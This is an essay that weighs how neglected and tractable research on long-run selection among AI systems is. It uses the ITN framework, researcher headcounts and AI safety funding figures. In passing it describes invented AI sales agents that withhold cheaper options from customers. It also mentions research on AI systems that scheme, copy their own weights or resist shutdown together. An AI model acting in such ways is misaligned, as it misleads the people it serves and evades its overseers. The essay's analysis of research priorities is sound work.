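# How neglected and how tractable is work on long-run selection among AI systems?

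## The two kinds of work and the method for comparing them

Selection dynamics are the process by which AI systems (or the organisations running them) that are better at persisting and spreading become more common over time. If many AI systems compete, and people keep copying the successful ones for decades, the systems that spread best may end up shaping the future, regardless of what anyone wanted. A small number of researchers study whether that would happen and whether anyone could do something about it. A larger number work on acute catastrophe reduction, preventing sudden, near-term disasters such as an AI takeover or an AI-assisted pandemic. Both kinds of work draw on much the same pool of people and donors, so analysts try to estimate where one more person or dollar would do more good. That additional good is the marginal value of the work, as opposed to the average good done by everyone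 already in the field.

### How selection could act on AI systems

Selection needs variation, copying and unequal success. It doesn't require anything to be alive or to want to survive. AI systems easily meet all three conditions. Developers release models in many versions, and customers configure them with different instructions. Software can be copied easily and exactly. Customers keep the systems that are profitable to use and drop the rest.

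Suppose 100 online retailers of equal size each use an AI sales agent. At 90 of them, the agent tells customers when a cheaper product would do. At the other ten, it doesn't, which earns slightly more, so those firms grow by 20 per cent a year while the rest grow by 10 per cent. After about 25 years, the less forthcoming agents handle half of all sales, and after about 50 years they handle 90 per cent, even though no retailer has changed how honest its agent is. These figures are invented, and the real process could run much faster, since a rival can copy a profitable agent in an afternoon.

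That outcome is an example of value drift, in which the goals that guide powerful actors gradually change in a way that those who held the earlier goals didn't choose. Selection is one cause of value drift. Other possible causes, such as careless retraining or sustained persuasion, don't require competition.

A takeover or a pandemic is an event, and much of the work against it consists of barriers that have to hold when it happens. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact, gives examples for pandemics: sequencing the genetic material in waste water to catch a new pathogen while it is still spreading unseen, stockpiling protective equipment, and fitting buildings with ultraviolet lights that sterilise the air. The guide also estimates that roughly 1,000 people work on AI alignment and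 control. Selection is gradual, so there is no single event to prepare for. A regulator who inspected the imaginary retail market in any single year would find that the quiet agents had gained about two percentage points at most, and a rule that stopped them would have to stay in force, because keeping quiet would still be profitable the year after.

Two neighbouring fields overlap with this one. The first is gradual disempowerment, the loss of human control as AI replaces people step by step in the economy, government and culture. *Gradual disempowerment*, published by 80,000 Hours, summarises the argument of Jan Kulveit and his co-authors that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on human workers, voters and consumers, and that AI removes this dependence. Competition drives much of this process. For example, if a financial firm's AI trading systems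 beat human traders, its competitors adopt AI too, and a board that later tries to overrule its AI advisers sees its share price fall. 80,000 Hours lists a future dominated by "fierce Darwinian competition between various digital agents" among the possible outcomes.

Still, either process can occur without the other. A government with no serious rivals could automate its civil service and stop needing its citizens, which would disempower them with hardly any selection. Selection among AI systems could also continue while people kept formal control of them, or long after people had lost it.

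Multi-agent safety is research on risks that arise from interactions among several AI systems. Two pricing agents that learn within a week to keep prices high together are a multi-agent problem, even if nobody has copied either of them. Selection, by contrast, requires repeated rounds of copying. A researcher who runs a population of agents through many such rounds works in both fields, which makes it harder to count the researchers in each.

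### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The usual tool for comparing such problems comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. EA Forum's *ITN framework* traces it to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, later Open Philanthropy and now Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put it in quantitative form in late 2014. In that form it is a product of three ratios:

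$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}}=\frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ solved}}\times\frac{\%\text{ solved}}{\%\text{ more resources}}\times\frac{\%\text{ more resources}}{\text{extra person}}$$

Scale is the good done divided by the percentage of the problem solved. Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved divided by the percentage increase in resources. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources from adding one person, which is large when few people already work on the problem. Multiplying the three cancels both percentages and leaves the good done by one extra person, which is the marginal value.

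Suppose that solving a problem completely would do 1,000 units of good, so that solving 1 per cent of it does 10. Suppose also that 50 people work on the problem, and that a 1 per cent increase in resources solves 0.1 per cent of it. One more person is a 2 per cent increase, and so does 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2 units of good. The same calculation works with dollars instead of people.

*Against neglectedness*, a critical essay on the EA Forum, points out that since the middle terms cancel, one could just as well multiply and divide by the number of dragons in Westeros. A defender replied in the comments that nobody can measure good per extra person directly, while the separate ratios tend to be easier to estimate and compare. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, noted that the product equals expected value only under idealised definitions, which probably do not describe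 how people use the three factors in practice. The defender seems right about the purpose of the split, but the identity is true of every problem, so it can't support anyone's estimate of the ratios.

Tractability is the most troublesome ratio. 80,000 Hours, which calls it solvability, used to score it qualitatively. In early 2017, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* redefined the term as the share of a problem that doubling the resources would be expected to solve. That share might be 10 to 100 per cent for a problem where progress is easy and 1 per cent for one where it is slow.

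The full rubric in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* runs from 0.01 per cent to 100 per cent. It converts each factor to points, with two points for every factor of ten, so that analysts can add instead of multiplying. A field with 100 full-time staff gets 8 points for neglectedness and a field with 1,000 gets 6. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when the totals differ by 4 points or more, and treats a gap of 3 or less as a close call. A tenfold difference in headcount is worth only 2 points, so it isn't enough on its own to rank one field above another with confidence.

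80,000 Hours adds two rules. First, analysts should usually count only direct effort, meaning work intended to solve the problem, and account for helpful work done with other aims by lowering the tractability score. Its example is ageing, where general biomedical research probably accounts for most of the progress. Second, analysts should use the same definition of the problem for scale and for neglectedness. This rule is easy to break when scoring selection dynamics. An analyst might base the scale on everything that could go wrong in a competitive long-run future, but base neglectedness on the few people who publish on selection among AI systems. The resulting score would be high mostly because the two definitions differ.

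### Logarithmic returns

A small field looks attractive in this framework because of an assumption about tractability, that each doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem (logarithmic returns). Growing from 50 people to 100 then achieves as much as growing from 500 to 1,000, but takes 50 recruits instead of 500.

Take two problems of equal scale, and let a doubling solve 10 per cent of either. If $N$ people already work on a problem, one more solves a share equal to

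$$10\%\times\log_2\frac{N+1}{N}$$

With 50 people in the field this comes to 0.286 per cent, and with 500 people to 0.029 per cent. The newcomer makes 9.9 times as much difference in the smaller field. The ratio approaches ten as the contribution gets smaller, because the slope of a logarithm at $N$ is proportional to $1/N$.

Dividing the 10 per cent by 50 gives 0.2 per cent per person, which is too low because the first people added in a doubling each achieve more than the last. A commenter on *Against neglectedness* illustrated this error with cash transfers. In the example, each villager already receives $2,000, and further payments bring diminishing benefits. Averaging over a doubling gives 2.5 units of benefit for the next $1,000, when it actually brings 3. The error is nearly the same proportion in a field of 50 as in a field of 500, so it barely affects the tenfold comparison.

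*Areas of endeavour*, by Cotton-Barratt, gives a reason to expect logarithmic returns. It considers a field with many separate problems whose difficulty varies smoothly over several orders of magnitude. It assumes that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. If people solve the easiest problems first, each step up in difficulty contains about as many problems, and about as much benefit, as the step below, but takes several times more resources to clear. Total benefit therefore grows with the logarithm of the resources invested. This result does not depend heavily on people choosing the easiest problems first. Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field where people don't know which problems are easiest and spread their effort equally over all of them. With 200 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last, doubling the resources invested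 from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the marginal value by a factor of 1.9, where an exact logarithm would give 2. With only 100 problems, the factor was 1.4.

Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and research on selection among AI systems is near its beginning.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that logarithmic returns also limit how much tractability can vary. Its baseline is a 10 per cent chance of solution per doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about a thousand times the resources, to reach an expected 10 per cent, and most problems that people can solve at all are easier than that. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable, but such opportunities are rare. Most problems should therefore fall between these two extremes,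 which differ in tractability by a factor of 100.

The range does not cover problems that may be impossible in principle, or problems for which nobody has a plan of attack. The essay's example is teleportation, which a researcher would not know how to start working on. Selection among AI systems is easier to start on than that, but 80,000 Hours says the best interventions for gradual disempowerment are unclear, and lists a possible lack of good solutions among the reasons to doubt that the problem is pressing. If work on selection turned out to have no plan of attack, it would achieve almost nothing, even with the tenfold bonus for a small field.

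### Objections to neglectedness as a guide

Some problems, such as developing a vaccine, yield no benefit until they are nearly solved. *Against neglectedness* argues that diminishing returns are largely irrelevant to such problems, because someone has to do all the work, easy and hard, and each hour contributes equally to the final payoff. An agreement among AI developers to limit some kind of competition might be like this, if one holdout could undo it.

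80,000 Hours replies that a 10 per cent chance of solving the whole problem has the same expected value as a certain solution to a tenth of it. Returns can therefore still be logarithmic, provided nobody knows how much effort the solution needs. If it might need 100, 1,000 or 10,000 person-years, with similar odds for each, then every doubling of effort has a similar chance of solving the problem. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* accepts this, but notes that logarithmic returns are what to assume in ignorance, and that people sometimes know better. When COVID-19 appeared, for example, increasing vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million plainly could not have supplied billions of people, while increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have.

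Returns may also rise before they fall. Feng, in another EA Forum post, describes an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, then rapid growth, then saturation. His main example is solar power, which attracted huge sums in 2025 and still, he argues, rewarded further investment because each addition made the grid, the storage industry and the supply chain more useful to the next. On such a curve, the fiftieth person in a field might achieve less than the five-hundredth. Saulius Šimčikas, whose argument is summarised in the EA Forum's entry on neglectedness, attributes low early returns to the set-up work that the first people in a very new cause have to do. Work on preventing catastrophes may have rising returns for another reason. *A formalization of negelectness and it's implications* observes that lowering the risk of extinction raises the expected value of the future, which makes each further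 reduction worth more. 80,000 Hours concedes that increasing returns might hold at very small scales, but thinks they are more common inside single organisations than across whole problems. It adds that exploring an empty field provides valuable information even when the answer is discouraging, which is the best argument for sending a few people into a field of this size but a weak argument for sending hundreds.

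A field may also be small because it is hopeless. *is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* sets this out with a simple model in which the marginal impact of a cause is

$$\frac{P+u}{r}$$

where $r$ is the resources already there, $P$ is the importance and tractability that an analyst can see, and $u$ is the part that the analyst cannot see but other funders perhaps can. If others spend their money at random, a small $r$ is simply good news. If they are well informed and share the analyst's values, they will have kept away from causes where $u$ is bad, and a small $r$ becomes a warning. Put $P$ at 10 for both a field of 50 and a field of 500. Should $u$ be zero for the large field and −9 for the small one, the marginal impacts are equal and the whole tenfold advantage has gone.

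A commenter on the tractability essay had encountered this while investigating adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors. The commenter found no organisations working on it, so donors had none to fund.

80,000 Hours agrees that neglectedness is a good sign only where others neglect a problem for bad reasons, and thinks that bad reasons are common. People who do not yet exist cannot vote or buy anything, so governments and markets undervalue whatever mainly affects them. The essay with the model reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends that analysts look at how far other people's values differ from their own, and prefer causes that others neglect because of those differences.

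Ordinary firms and ministries would spend little on the goals of AI systems a century from now even if work on selection dynamics were promising, so their low spending is no evidence that the work is hopeless. But funders who care a great deal about the distant future, and who already pay for AI safety work, have also put most of their money elsewhere. Because they share the relevant values and know the subject, their reluctance should count as some evidence that the work is hard to make progress on, though they may just not have got round to it.

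Finally, present resources are a poor guide to future ones. 80,000 Hours says it has no general solution to this, and suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they stand. For example, suppose that people will devote 10,000 person-years to each of two problems before either is settled, and that returns are logarithmic in the total. Then one more person-year adds one part in 10,000 to the total for either problem, whether 50 or 500 people work on it today. This matters especially for slow problems, because there is more time for help to arrive, possibly including help from more capable AI.

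Feng's defence is that an early contribution can draw in others, whereas a contribution to a crowded field probably changes nobody's plans. The commenter with the vaccine example agrees that early work often spurs later spending, but gives it no credit for spending that was coming anyway, and says it was already obvious in 2020 that a vaccine would be useful. The need for work on selection is much less obvious, so early work on it may deserve credit for bringing other people in, but a calculation that divides by today's headcount does not measure that effect.

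## Counting the researchers

Judging how neglected selection dynamics are requires comparing the number of people who work on them with the larger number who work on acute catastrophes. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) is the fullest attempt to estimate the larger number. It estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 on non-technical AI safety, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. One FTE is one person's full working time for a year, or the same amount split among several people. McAleese's previous count, in 2022, was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

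### How McAleese counted

McAleese began with a spreadsheet of the organisations he knew of that work on technical AI safety, and gave each a founding year and a single research category. He then estimated the FTEs at each one from its team page, LinkedIn, and its publications and their listed authors. He describes the final figure for each organisation as "an intuitive guess", and his total is the sum of these figures.

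The technical rows sum to 629, though the bottom line of the table still shows 645, a total from before he corrected one of the rows. Excluding three organisations listed as closing in 2024, which had 25 FTEs between them, leaves 604. The non-technical rows sum to 489, while his text gives 500 for a slightly longer list. Every row is a guess, so neither discrepancy matters much.

An exponential curve fitted the technical data best. On that curve, the number of organisations grows by 24 per cent a year and the number of FTEs by 21 per cent, which doubles FTEs about every 3.6 years. For non-technical work he reports growth of roughly 30 per cent a year, although he also says that a straight line fits those data well, in which case the percentage rate would not be constant. More than 300 researchers now have the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar, up from 45 in 2022.

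The estimated growth rate of 21 per cent a year for technical researchers is probably too low, because McAleese gave every organisation its 2025 size in every year since it opened. He counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind from 2010 onwards, for example. This overstates the early totals and makes growth look slower. One commenter recalled at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI in 2015. McAleese had estimated about 50, and agreed that this was too high. His technical totals doubled between 2022 and 2025, which is 26 per cent a year, though part of that increase came from a longer list of organisations.

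### Faults in the count

Readers of the post found several problems. The simplest was that Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, appeared twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. McAleese removed the extra row, and the organisation now has one entry, with 30 FTEs.

Two readers thought the figures for the large labs were too low. The table lists 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, but one of the readers put DeepMind's safety team alone at more than 40. McAleese said he had based the figures on the labs' research agendas and outputs, and had counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally. He accepted that this could miss many staff who work on safety some of the time.

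A second survey suggests that McAleese's figure for OpenAI, at least, is too low. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the third edition of an annual catalogue of who works on what. It lists 17 people as "some names" from OpenAI's safety teams, two more than McAleese estimated for the whole company. Some of the 17 may not work on safety full-time, but the list is explicitly incomplete. Arb Research also estimates that more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" do what it calls iterative alignment, the everyday work of nudging a model's outputs in the right direction during training. Most of them work in product-facing teams that McAleese left out. Counting them as safety researchers would nearly double McAleese's technical total.

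A commenter who compared the two editions raised the most general objection. In 2022, McAleese estimated that there had been fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 he had raised that estimate to more than 100. The commenter reasoned that if each edition finds people who had already been working for years, the current one must be missing people too. From past revisions, the commenter inferred an undercount of 50 to 100 per cent, which would put the technical field at 900 to 1,200 FTEs.

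McAleese replied that the list had grown and the method had changed. The 2022 edition assumed that each organisation started with one person and grew steadily, whereas the 2025 edition counts each at its full size from the start. The new method raises the figure for 2016 even if no new people are found, so the revisions are weaker evidence of an undercount than they look. Some undercount still seems likely, given the laboratories. If it affects every research area equally, it doesn't change a comparison between them.

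80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control. This is not an independent check, because 80,000 Hours derived the figure from McAleese's total of 1,100, according to a footnote. McAleese's total includes 50 people at the European AI Office and 20 at Pause AI, a campaign group, and few of these 70 can be doing alignment or control research. The technical half of his count, about 600 people, fits 80,000 Hours' description better.

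The same guide says that for many other AI risks the number of people working on them is "in the tens", and that only tens work directly on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power. The footnote for that last figure cites a table of historical world incomes, presumably by mistake, so readers can't trace the estimate. 80,000 Hours lists gradual disempowerment as an emerging issue where the right person might do even more good than on its top-ranked problems, but doesn't estimate how many people work on it.

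### Which organisations work on anything close to selection?

McAleese lists no category for selection among AI systems. The closest is "multi-agent alignment", with 11 FTEs: 8 in the research group of Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who applies game theory to AI, and 3 at Softmax, a company led by Emmett Shear. "Lock-in risk research" has 2, both at Formation Research. Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Selection could lead to such a state, or such a state could stop selection. The Alignment of Complex Systems group, where Jan Kulveit works on gradual disempowerment, has 5 FTEs, listed under "interdisciplinary".

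Together these come to 18 FTEs, or 3 per cent of the technical total. The interpretability rows sum to 122 FTEs, and the rows for evals (tests of what AI systems can and will do) sum to 100.

Eighteen is probably too low. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems, is in neither of McAleese's tables. He can't have excluded it just for being a funder, because his non-technical table includes Open Philanthropy, with 15 FTEs. He also puts each organisation's technical staff in a single category, so any work they do on other subjects isn't counted under those subjects. His table gives AI control, which means getting useful work safely from AI systems that may be trying to subvert their overseers, only 11 FTEs, the same as multi-agent alignment. But Arb Research lists the UK's AI Security Institute, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as working on control,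 and McAleese puts all four in other categories. His table would miss multi-agent research at a large laboratory in the same way.

Arb Research sorts the field by research agenda instead of by organisation, so it can catch some of this work. Its 2025 edition has a new section, "multi-agent first", with six entries:

| Entry | Aim of the work | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning to context | Fit AI to the roles people play in good existing practices and institutions | 5 |
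| Aligning to the social contract | Take the rules for AI from civic principles that people could agree on | 5–10 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Model how AI agents behave together, with game theory among other tools | 10 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | Test and audit groups of AI agents | 10–15 |
| Aligned to who? | Take account of the variety of human values and cultures | 5–15 |
| Aligning what? | Align markets, institutions and other systems above or below the level of a single AI | 5–10 |
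| Sum | | 40–65 |

Arb's staff made these estimates quickly, spending about two hours on each entry, and describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all of the material. A commenter from AE Studio, which has an entry elsewhere in the review, found that the three papers listed there had correct links but invented titles, apparently written by a language model. There is no particular reason to think the FTE figures were also invented, but they deserve no more trust than McAleese's.

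The sum also counts some people more than once. Arb Research warns that people can appear under several entries, and in this section many do. All ten names under "Aligning what?" and seven of the nine under "Tools for aligning multiple AIs" also appear under "Theory for aligning multiple AIs". Conitzer is in three of the six entries.

Arb doesn't explain how it counts a researcher who appears under two entries. If that researcher adds half an FTE to each, the total of 40 to 65 is right. If that researcher adds a whole FTE to each, the total is too high, and removing the repeats by dropping "Aligning what?" and seven ninths of the tools entry lowers it to between 27 and 43. This correction is crude, since some of the names belong to whole organisations, but it is large enough to show that 65 is a generous estimate.

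Very little of this work concerns long-run selection. Arb Research lists 62 outputs under the six entries, a few of them twice. They include a study of how people make moral decisions about allocating kidneys, a method for interpreting statutes, a paper on political neutrality and a dataset of decision theory puzzles. About five have titles that suggest competition, evolution or the gradual loss of human influence. For example, El and Zou write about language models that compete for audiences, and Payne and Alloui-Cros use evolutionary game theory to study the strategic behavior of language models. The list also includes a paper on gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and his co-authors, oddly under "Aligned to who?".

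In the same review, research on single systems has many more people. The entry for scheming evals, which test whether a model secretly pursues its own goals while pretending to comply, has 30 to 60 FTEs, about as many as the whole multi-agent section. AI deception evals have 30 to 80, and capability evals have more than 100. These entries also share people, so adding them would overstate the total. One eval entry, with 10 to 20 FTEs, is relevant to selection. It covers tests of whether an AI system can obtain its own weights (the numbers that define it), find computing power and start copies of itself. Copying is one of the conditions for selection, though the people who run these tests mostly worry about a system that nobody can shut down.

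Like selection, several other areas of AI safety have few researchers. Several theoretical agendas in the review, including most work on corrigibility (getting an AI system to accept correction and shutdown), have 1 to 10 FTEs each, and the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical programme, has 3.

### Three nested counts

How neglected the problem looks depends on where an analyst draws its boundary. Three boundaries are defensible, each enclosing the one before.

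The narrowest count includes only work on long-run selection among AI systems. Five of the 62 outputs are on this topic, and if they took the same share of researchers' time, they represent three to five of the 40 to 65 FTEs. Adding the two at Formation Research gives five to seven, and removing Arb's repeats lowers that slightly. Five is a reasonable round figure, but the true number could easily be 2 or 10, because outputs are a poor measure of time when a blog post and a year-long experiment each count as one.

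A broader count includes all work on multi-agent safety and gradual disempowerment. Arb's section covers most of this work and comes to 27 to 43 FTEs with duplicates removed. Formation Research adds 2, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems among other subjects, adds the 5 listed in McAleese's non-technical table. The total is 34 to 50 FTEs, or roughly 40, not counting anyone at the Cooperative AI Foundation.

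The widest boundary also includes three academic fields: evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when successful ones get copied; multi-agent learning, which studies AI systems that learn in each other's presence; and cultural evolution, which studies how ideas and customs spread and change. Nobody seems to have published a headcount for these fields. The figure of 3,000 in the table below is an assumption, included to show how a number in the thousands would affect the estimate.

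The table applies the previous section's methods to each count, again assuming that doubling the number of people working on any problem would solve 10 per cent of it. The formula $12-2\log_{10}N$ extends 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale to a headcount of $N$.

| Boundary | FTEs | Share of the problem that one more person solves | Neglectedness points | Lead over AI safety as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
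| Long-run selection only | 5 | 2.6% | 10.6 | +4.7 |
| Plus multi-agent safety and gradual disempowerment | 40 | 0.36% | 8.8 | +2.9 |
| Plus three academic fields | 3,000 (assumed) | 0.005% | 5.0 | −0.9 |
| AI safety as a whole, for comparison | 1,100 | 0.013% | 5.9 | – |

On the narrow count, a newcomer to work on selection makes about 200 times as much difference as a newcomer to AI safety as a whole. This gives selection a lead of 4.7 points, above the 4 points that 80,000 Hours requires for a confident ranking, so headcount alone would put selection first if scale and tractability were equal. If 40 people work on selection, the advantage falls to a factor of 27 and the lead to 2.9 points, which makes the ranking close. If 3,000 do, selection is more crowded than AI safety as a whole.

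The narrow result is fragile. Its lead falls to 4 points at 11 people, so one grant to one new team could change the conclusion. It also assumes logarithmic returns at a size where Cotton-Barratt warned that they may not hold. The 2.6 per cent in the table would mean that the sixth person to work on the problem solves about a fortieth of it, which is hard to believe when nobody yet knows how to approach it. Small numbers don't rule out progress. A commenter on McAleese's post noted that the law of gravitation took one person, while the Apollo programme took about 400,000.

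Under 80,000 Hours' rule about direct effort, the academic fields should arguably be left out altogether, since hardly any evolutionary game theorists are trying to influence the goals of AI systems a century from now. But a newcomer can borrow the academics' models and theorems, which would have taken years to work out, and this makes the problem more tractable. The academics have also made some of the easiest discoveries already, which leaves less for the newcomer to add. An analyst might count a tenth of their work as relevant, which adds 300 FTEs to the 40 and cuts the lead over AI safety to 1 point.

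If academics in related fields count toward work on selection, they should also count toward work on acute catastrophes. Computer security, machine learning robustness and epidemiology all help to prevent such catastrophes, and together they are surely bigger than the three fields that bear on selection. Counting as broadly as possible for both kinds of work would probably make selection look neglected again. Even without these academics, the figure of 1,100 is only a rough count of the people working to prevent acute catastrophes. It leaves out everyone who works on pandemics and includes people at policy institutes whose concerns are much broader than takeover or mass death. Halving it would lower every lead in the table by 0.6 points.

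The middle count is probably the best of the three for someone deciding where to work. Work on selection differs from the rest of multi-agent safety mostly in its label, and a researcher who already runs populations of AI agents could switch to selection within weeks if it began to look promising. The narrow count excludes such researchers, as if they were no closer to the subject than anyone else. An estimate of scale used with the middle count has to include the harm from collusion among AI agents and from gradual disempowerment, as well as the harm from selection.

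These figures are for 2025, and there seems to be no newer count of the same kind. If McAleese's growth rates have held, AI safety had about 1,400 FTEs by autumn 2026. Arb Research's estimate of around 20 per cent annual growth in the technical field would imply slightly fewer. The ratios in the table stay the same if selection work has grown at the same pace, but a field this small seldom grows smoothly. Softmax and Formation Research, which both date from 2025, together raised McAleese's multi-agent and lock-in categories from 8 FTEs to 13 in a single year.

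## Counting the money

Funding is another measure of neglectedness, and it has been growing much faster than headcount. The fullest recent tally is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, which runs a website where donors fund projects in public. As of its last update on 1 November 2026, the rows of its main table sum to about $0.57 billion given to AI safety in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. If McAleese's growth rates have held, the number of people in the field grew by about a quarter in the same time.

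### How Manifund arrived at its figures

Manifund added up the year's grants for funders that publish them. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, lists 232 grants worth $409 million in 2025 across two of its funds. For 2026, Manifund relied mostly on giving plans that funders had stated in blog posts, on their websites or in job advertisements. Where a funder had published nothing useful, Manifund made an estimate.

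| Funder | 2025, $m | Expected 2026, $m | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | A post about its plans |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate, from $130 million of grants it was finalising in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A target in hiring material, since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | An "up to" figure on its website |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | An archived job advertisement |
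| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its own forecast for a round with no published results |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | Mostly payments so far and pledges |
| Sum | 566 | 1,852 | |

The top five rows make up 89 per cent of the 2026 total, and all five are based on plans or targets. Coefficient's plan is the easiest to check. By mid-October its public lists contained $287 million of grants for 2026. Three large commitments it announced elsewhere add about $240 million, so the grants and commitments together account for slightly more than half of the planned $1 billion. Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for "catastrophic risks", which could include pandemics. If all five funders gave half the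 amount in the table, the total for 2026 would be about $1.03 billion.

Other errors make the total too low, because the databases have gaps. Coefficient said it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, but its database lists only $324 million for the whole of its main AI fund. The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026, left about 123 grants worth $4.9 million off its public list. Manifund's table also leaves out most government money, the AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, and gifts in kind, such as the computing power, valued at $250 million over five years, that NVIDIA committed to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

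Some money appears twice, for example when Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, which then makes its own grants. Manifund thinks this shouldn't change the overall picture much. That seems right, since removing BlueDot and Manifund from the table would lower the 2026 total by only 1 per cent.

### The multi-agent safety call

The clearest example of funding for work near selection dynamics is a joint call for research proposals on multi-agent safety, worth up to $10 million. Google DeepMind announced it in June in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), with four partners: Schmidt Sciences (Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation), the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the Cooperative AI Foundation, and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. The sum is about 0.5 per cent of the funding Manifund expects for AI safety in 2026.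 This overstates the call's share, because projects can run for two years and only one of the five organisations is in Manifund's table. Coefficient's July grant to one organisation, Resolution, was 16 times the call's maximum.

Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out the call's four priority areas. One is sandboxes and testbeds, which are simulated environments where populations of advanced AI agents interact for long periods with realistic tools, memories and economic constraints. A researcher could study selection in such a simulation by adding a rule that copies the most profitable agents and deletes the least profitable. Another area, the science of agent networks, is the closest of the four to long-run selection. It covers how the abilities and failures of a population depend on its size, its mix of agents and the connections between them, and it includes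 tests for groups of agents that accumulate influence or resist shutdown together.

The funders also want work on agent infrastructure, the systems that let agents prove their identity, build a reputation and make binding commitments. This infrastructure could change which traits selection favors. In the imaginary retail market of the first section, shoppers presumably couldn't tell which agents were holding back advice, and a reliable record of each agent's conduct might have kept customers with the honest ones. The remaining area is oversight and control, which includes detecting collusion, tracing a failure back to the agents that caused it, and building circuit breakers for unstable networks. These tools suit sudden trouble better than slow change, since a shift of two percentage points a year wouldn't trip a circuit breaker.

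None of the questions listed under the four areas is about which kinds of agent become more common as people copy the successful ones. The funders describe the questions as guidance, so a good experiment on selection might still qualify, but much of the existing work would not. The funders rule out toy systems, including simple repeated games with no credible route to realistic AI agents, which excludes a lot of evolutionary game theory. They also rule out purely conceptual work, so many of the arguments about gradual disempowerment would not qualify either. They will not fund solutions that depend on one overseer controlling every agent, although a single authority that can forbid harmful competition is an obvious remedy for selection.

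A more favourable selection criterion in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes a commercial solution unlikely. Work on selection among AI systems should do well on it, since commercial competition is a large part of the problem. The same guidelines list grants of up to $300,000 for exploratory projects and up to $1 million for more ambitious ones.

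The partners expected to announce awards in autumn 2026. As of 1 November Manifund had found none, but several weeks of autumn remained. Schmidt Sciences had missed its summer dates for two other AI safety calls, so these awards may come late too.

Ten million dollars would be a lot for a field of this size. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, including overheads and computing, the call would pay for 50 person-years, or 25 FTEs for two years. About 40 FTEs now work on multi-agent safety and gradual disempowerment combined. If a fifth of the money went to experiments on selection, it would pay for five FTEs over the same two years, as many as the narrowest count finds in the whole field. Some of the money will go to people who already do this work, so the field would grow by less than this.

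### Other money for interacting agents

The Cooperative AI Foundation's own budget is small. It spent £1.73 million (about $2.2 million) in 2024, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024). Of this, £1.03 million went on grants, including PhD fellowships, and most of the rest on staff and events. Its income was £2.37 million, nearly all of it from Macroscopic, a Swiss grantmaker, which paid $3 million that year as part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million. The foundation is the best-known charity in the field, but it would have to rely on its reserves if Macroscopic stopped funding it.

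Little of the foundation's money has gone to long-run selection. Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) lists 12 grants up to December 2024, worth roughly $3.1 million. Two are fairly close to the topic. Wolfram Barfuss at the University of Bonn received €172,000 to study when large groups of learning agents start to cooperate without being designed to, and Max Kleiman-Weiner at the University of Washington received about $294,000 to study how cooperative norms emerge among self-interested agents. Neither grant description mentions copying the agents that do best. The other ten grants are less closely related. One of the two largest, for $500,000, pays for a study of how people judge whether one agent has helped or hindered another.

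ARIA's Scaling Trust programme is far bigger, at nearly £50 million (about $65 million) according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. It pays for research and tools that let AI agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. The first teams' projects include automated design and auditing of protocols for agents, watermarks hidden in robots' movements, and models that learn to produce a checkable proof with each answer. This is multi-agent safety on a broad definition, but it relates to selection in the same way as the joint call's infrastructure work, because it could make honest agents easier to recognise and so perhaps more successful.

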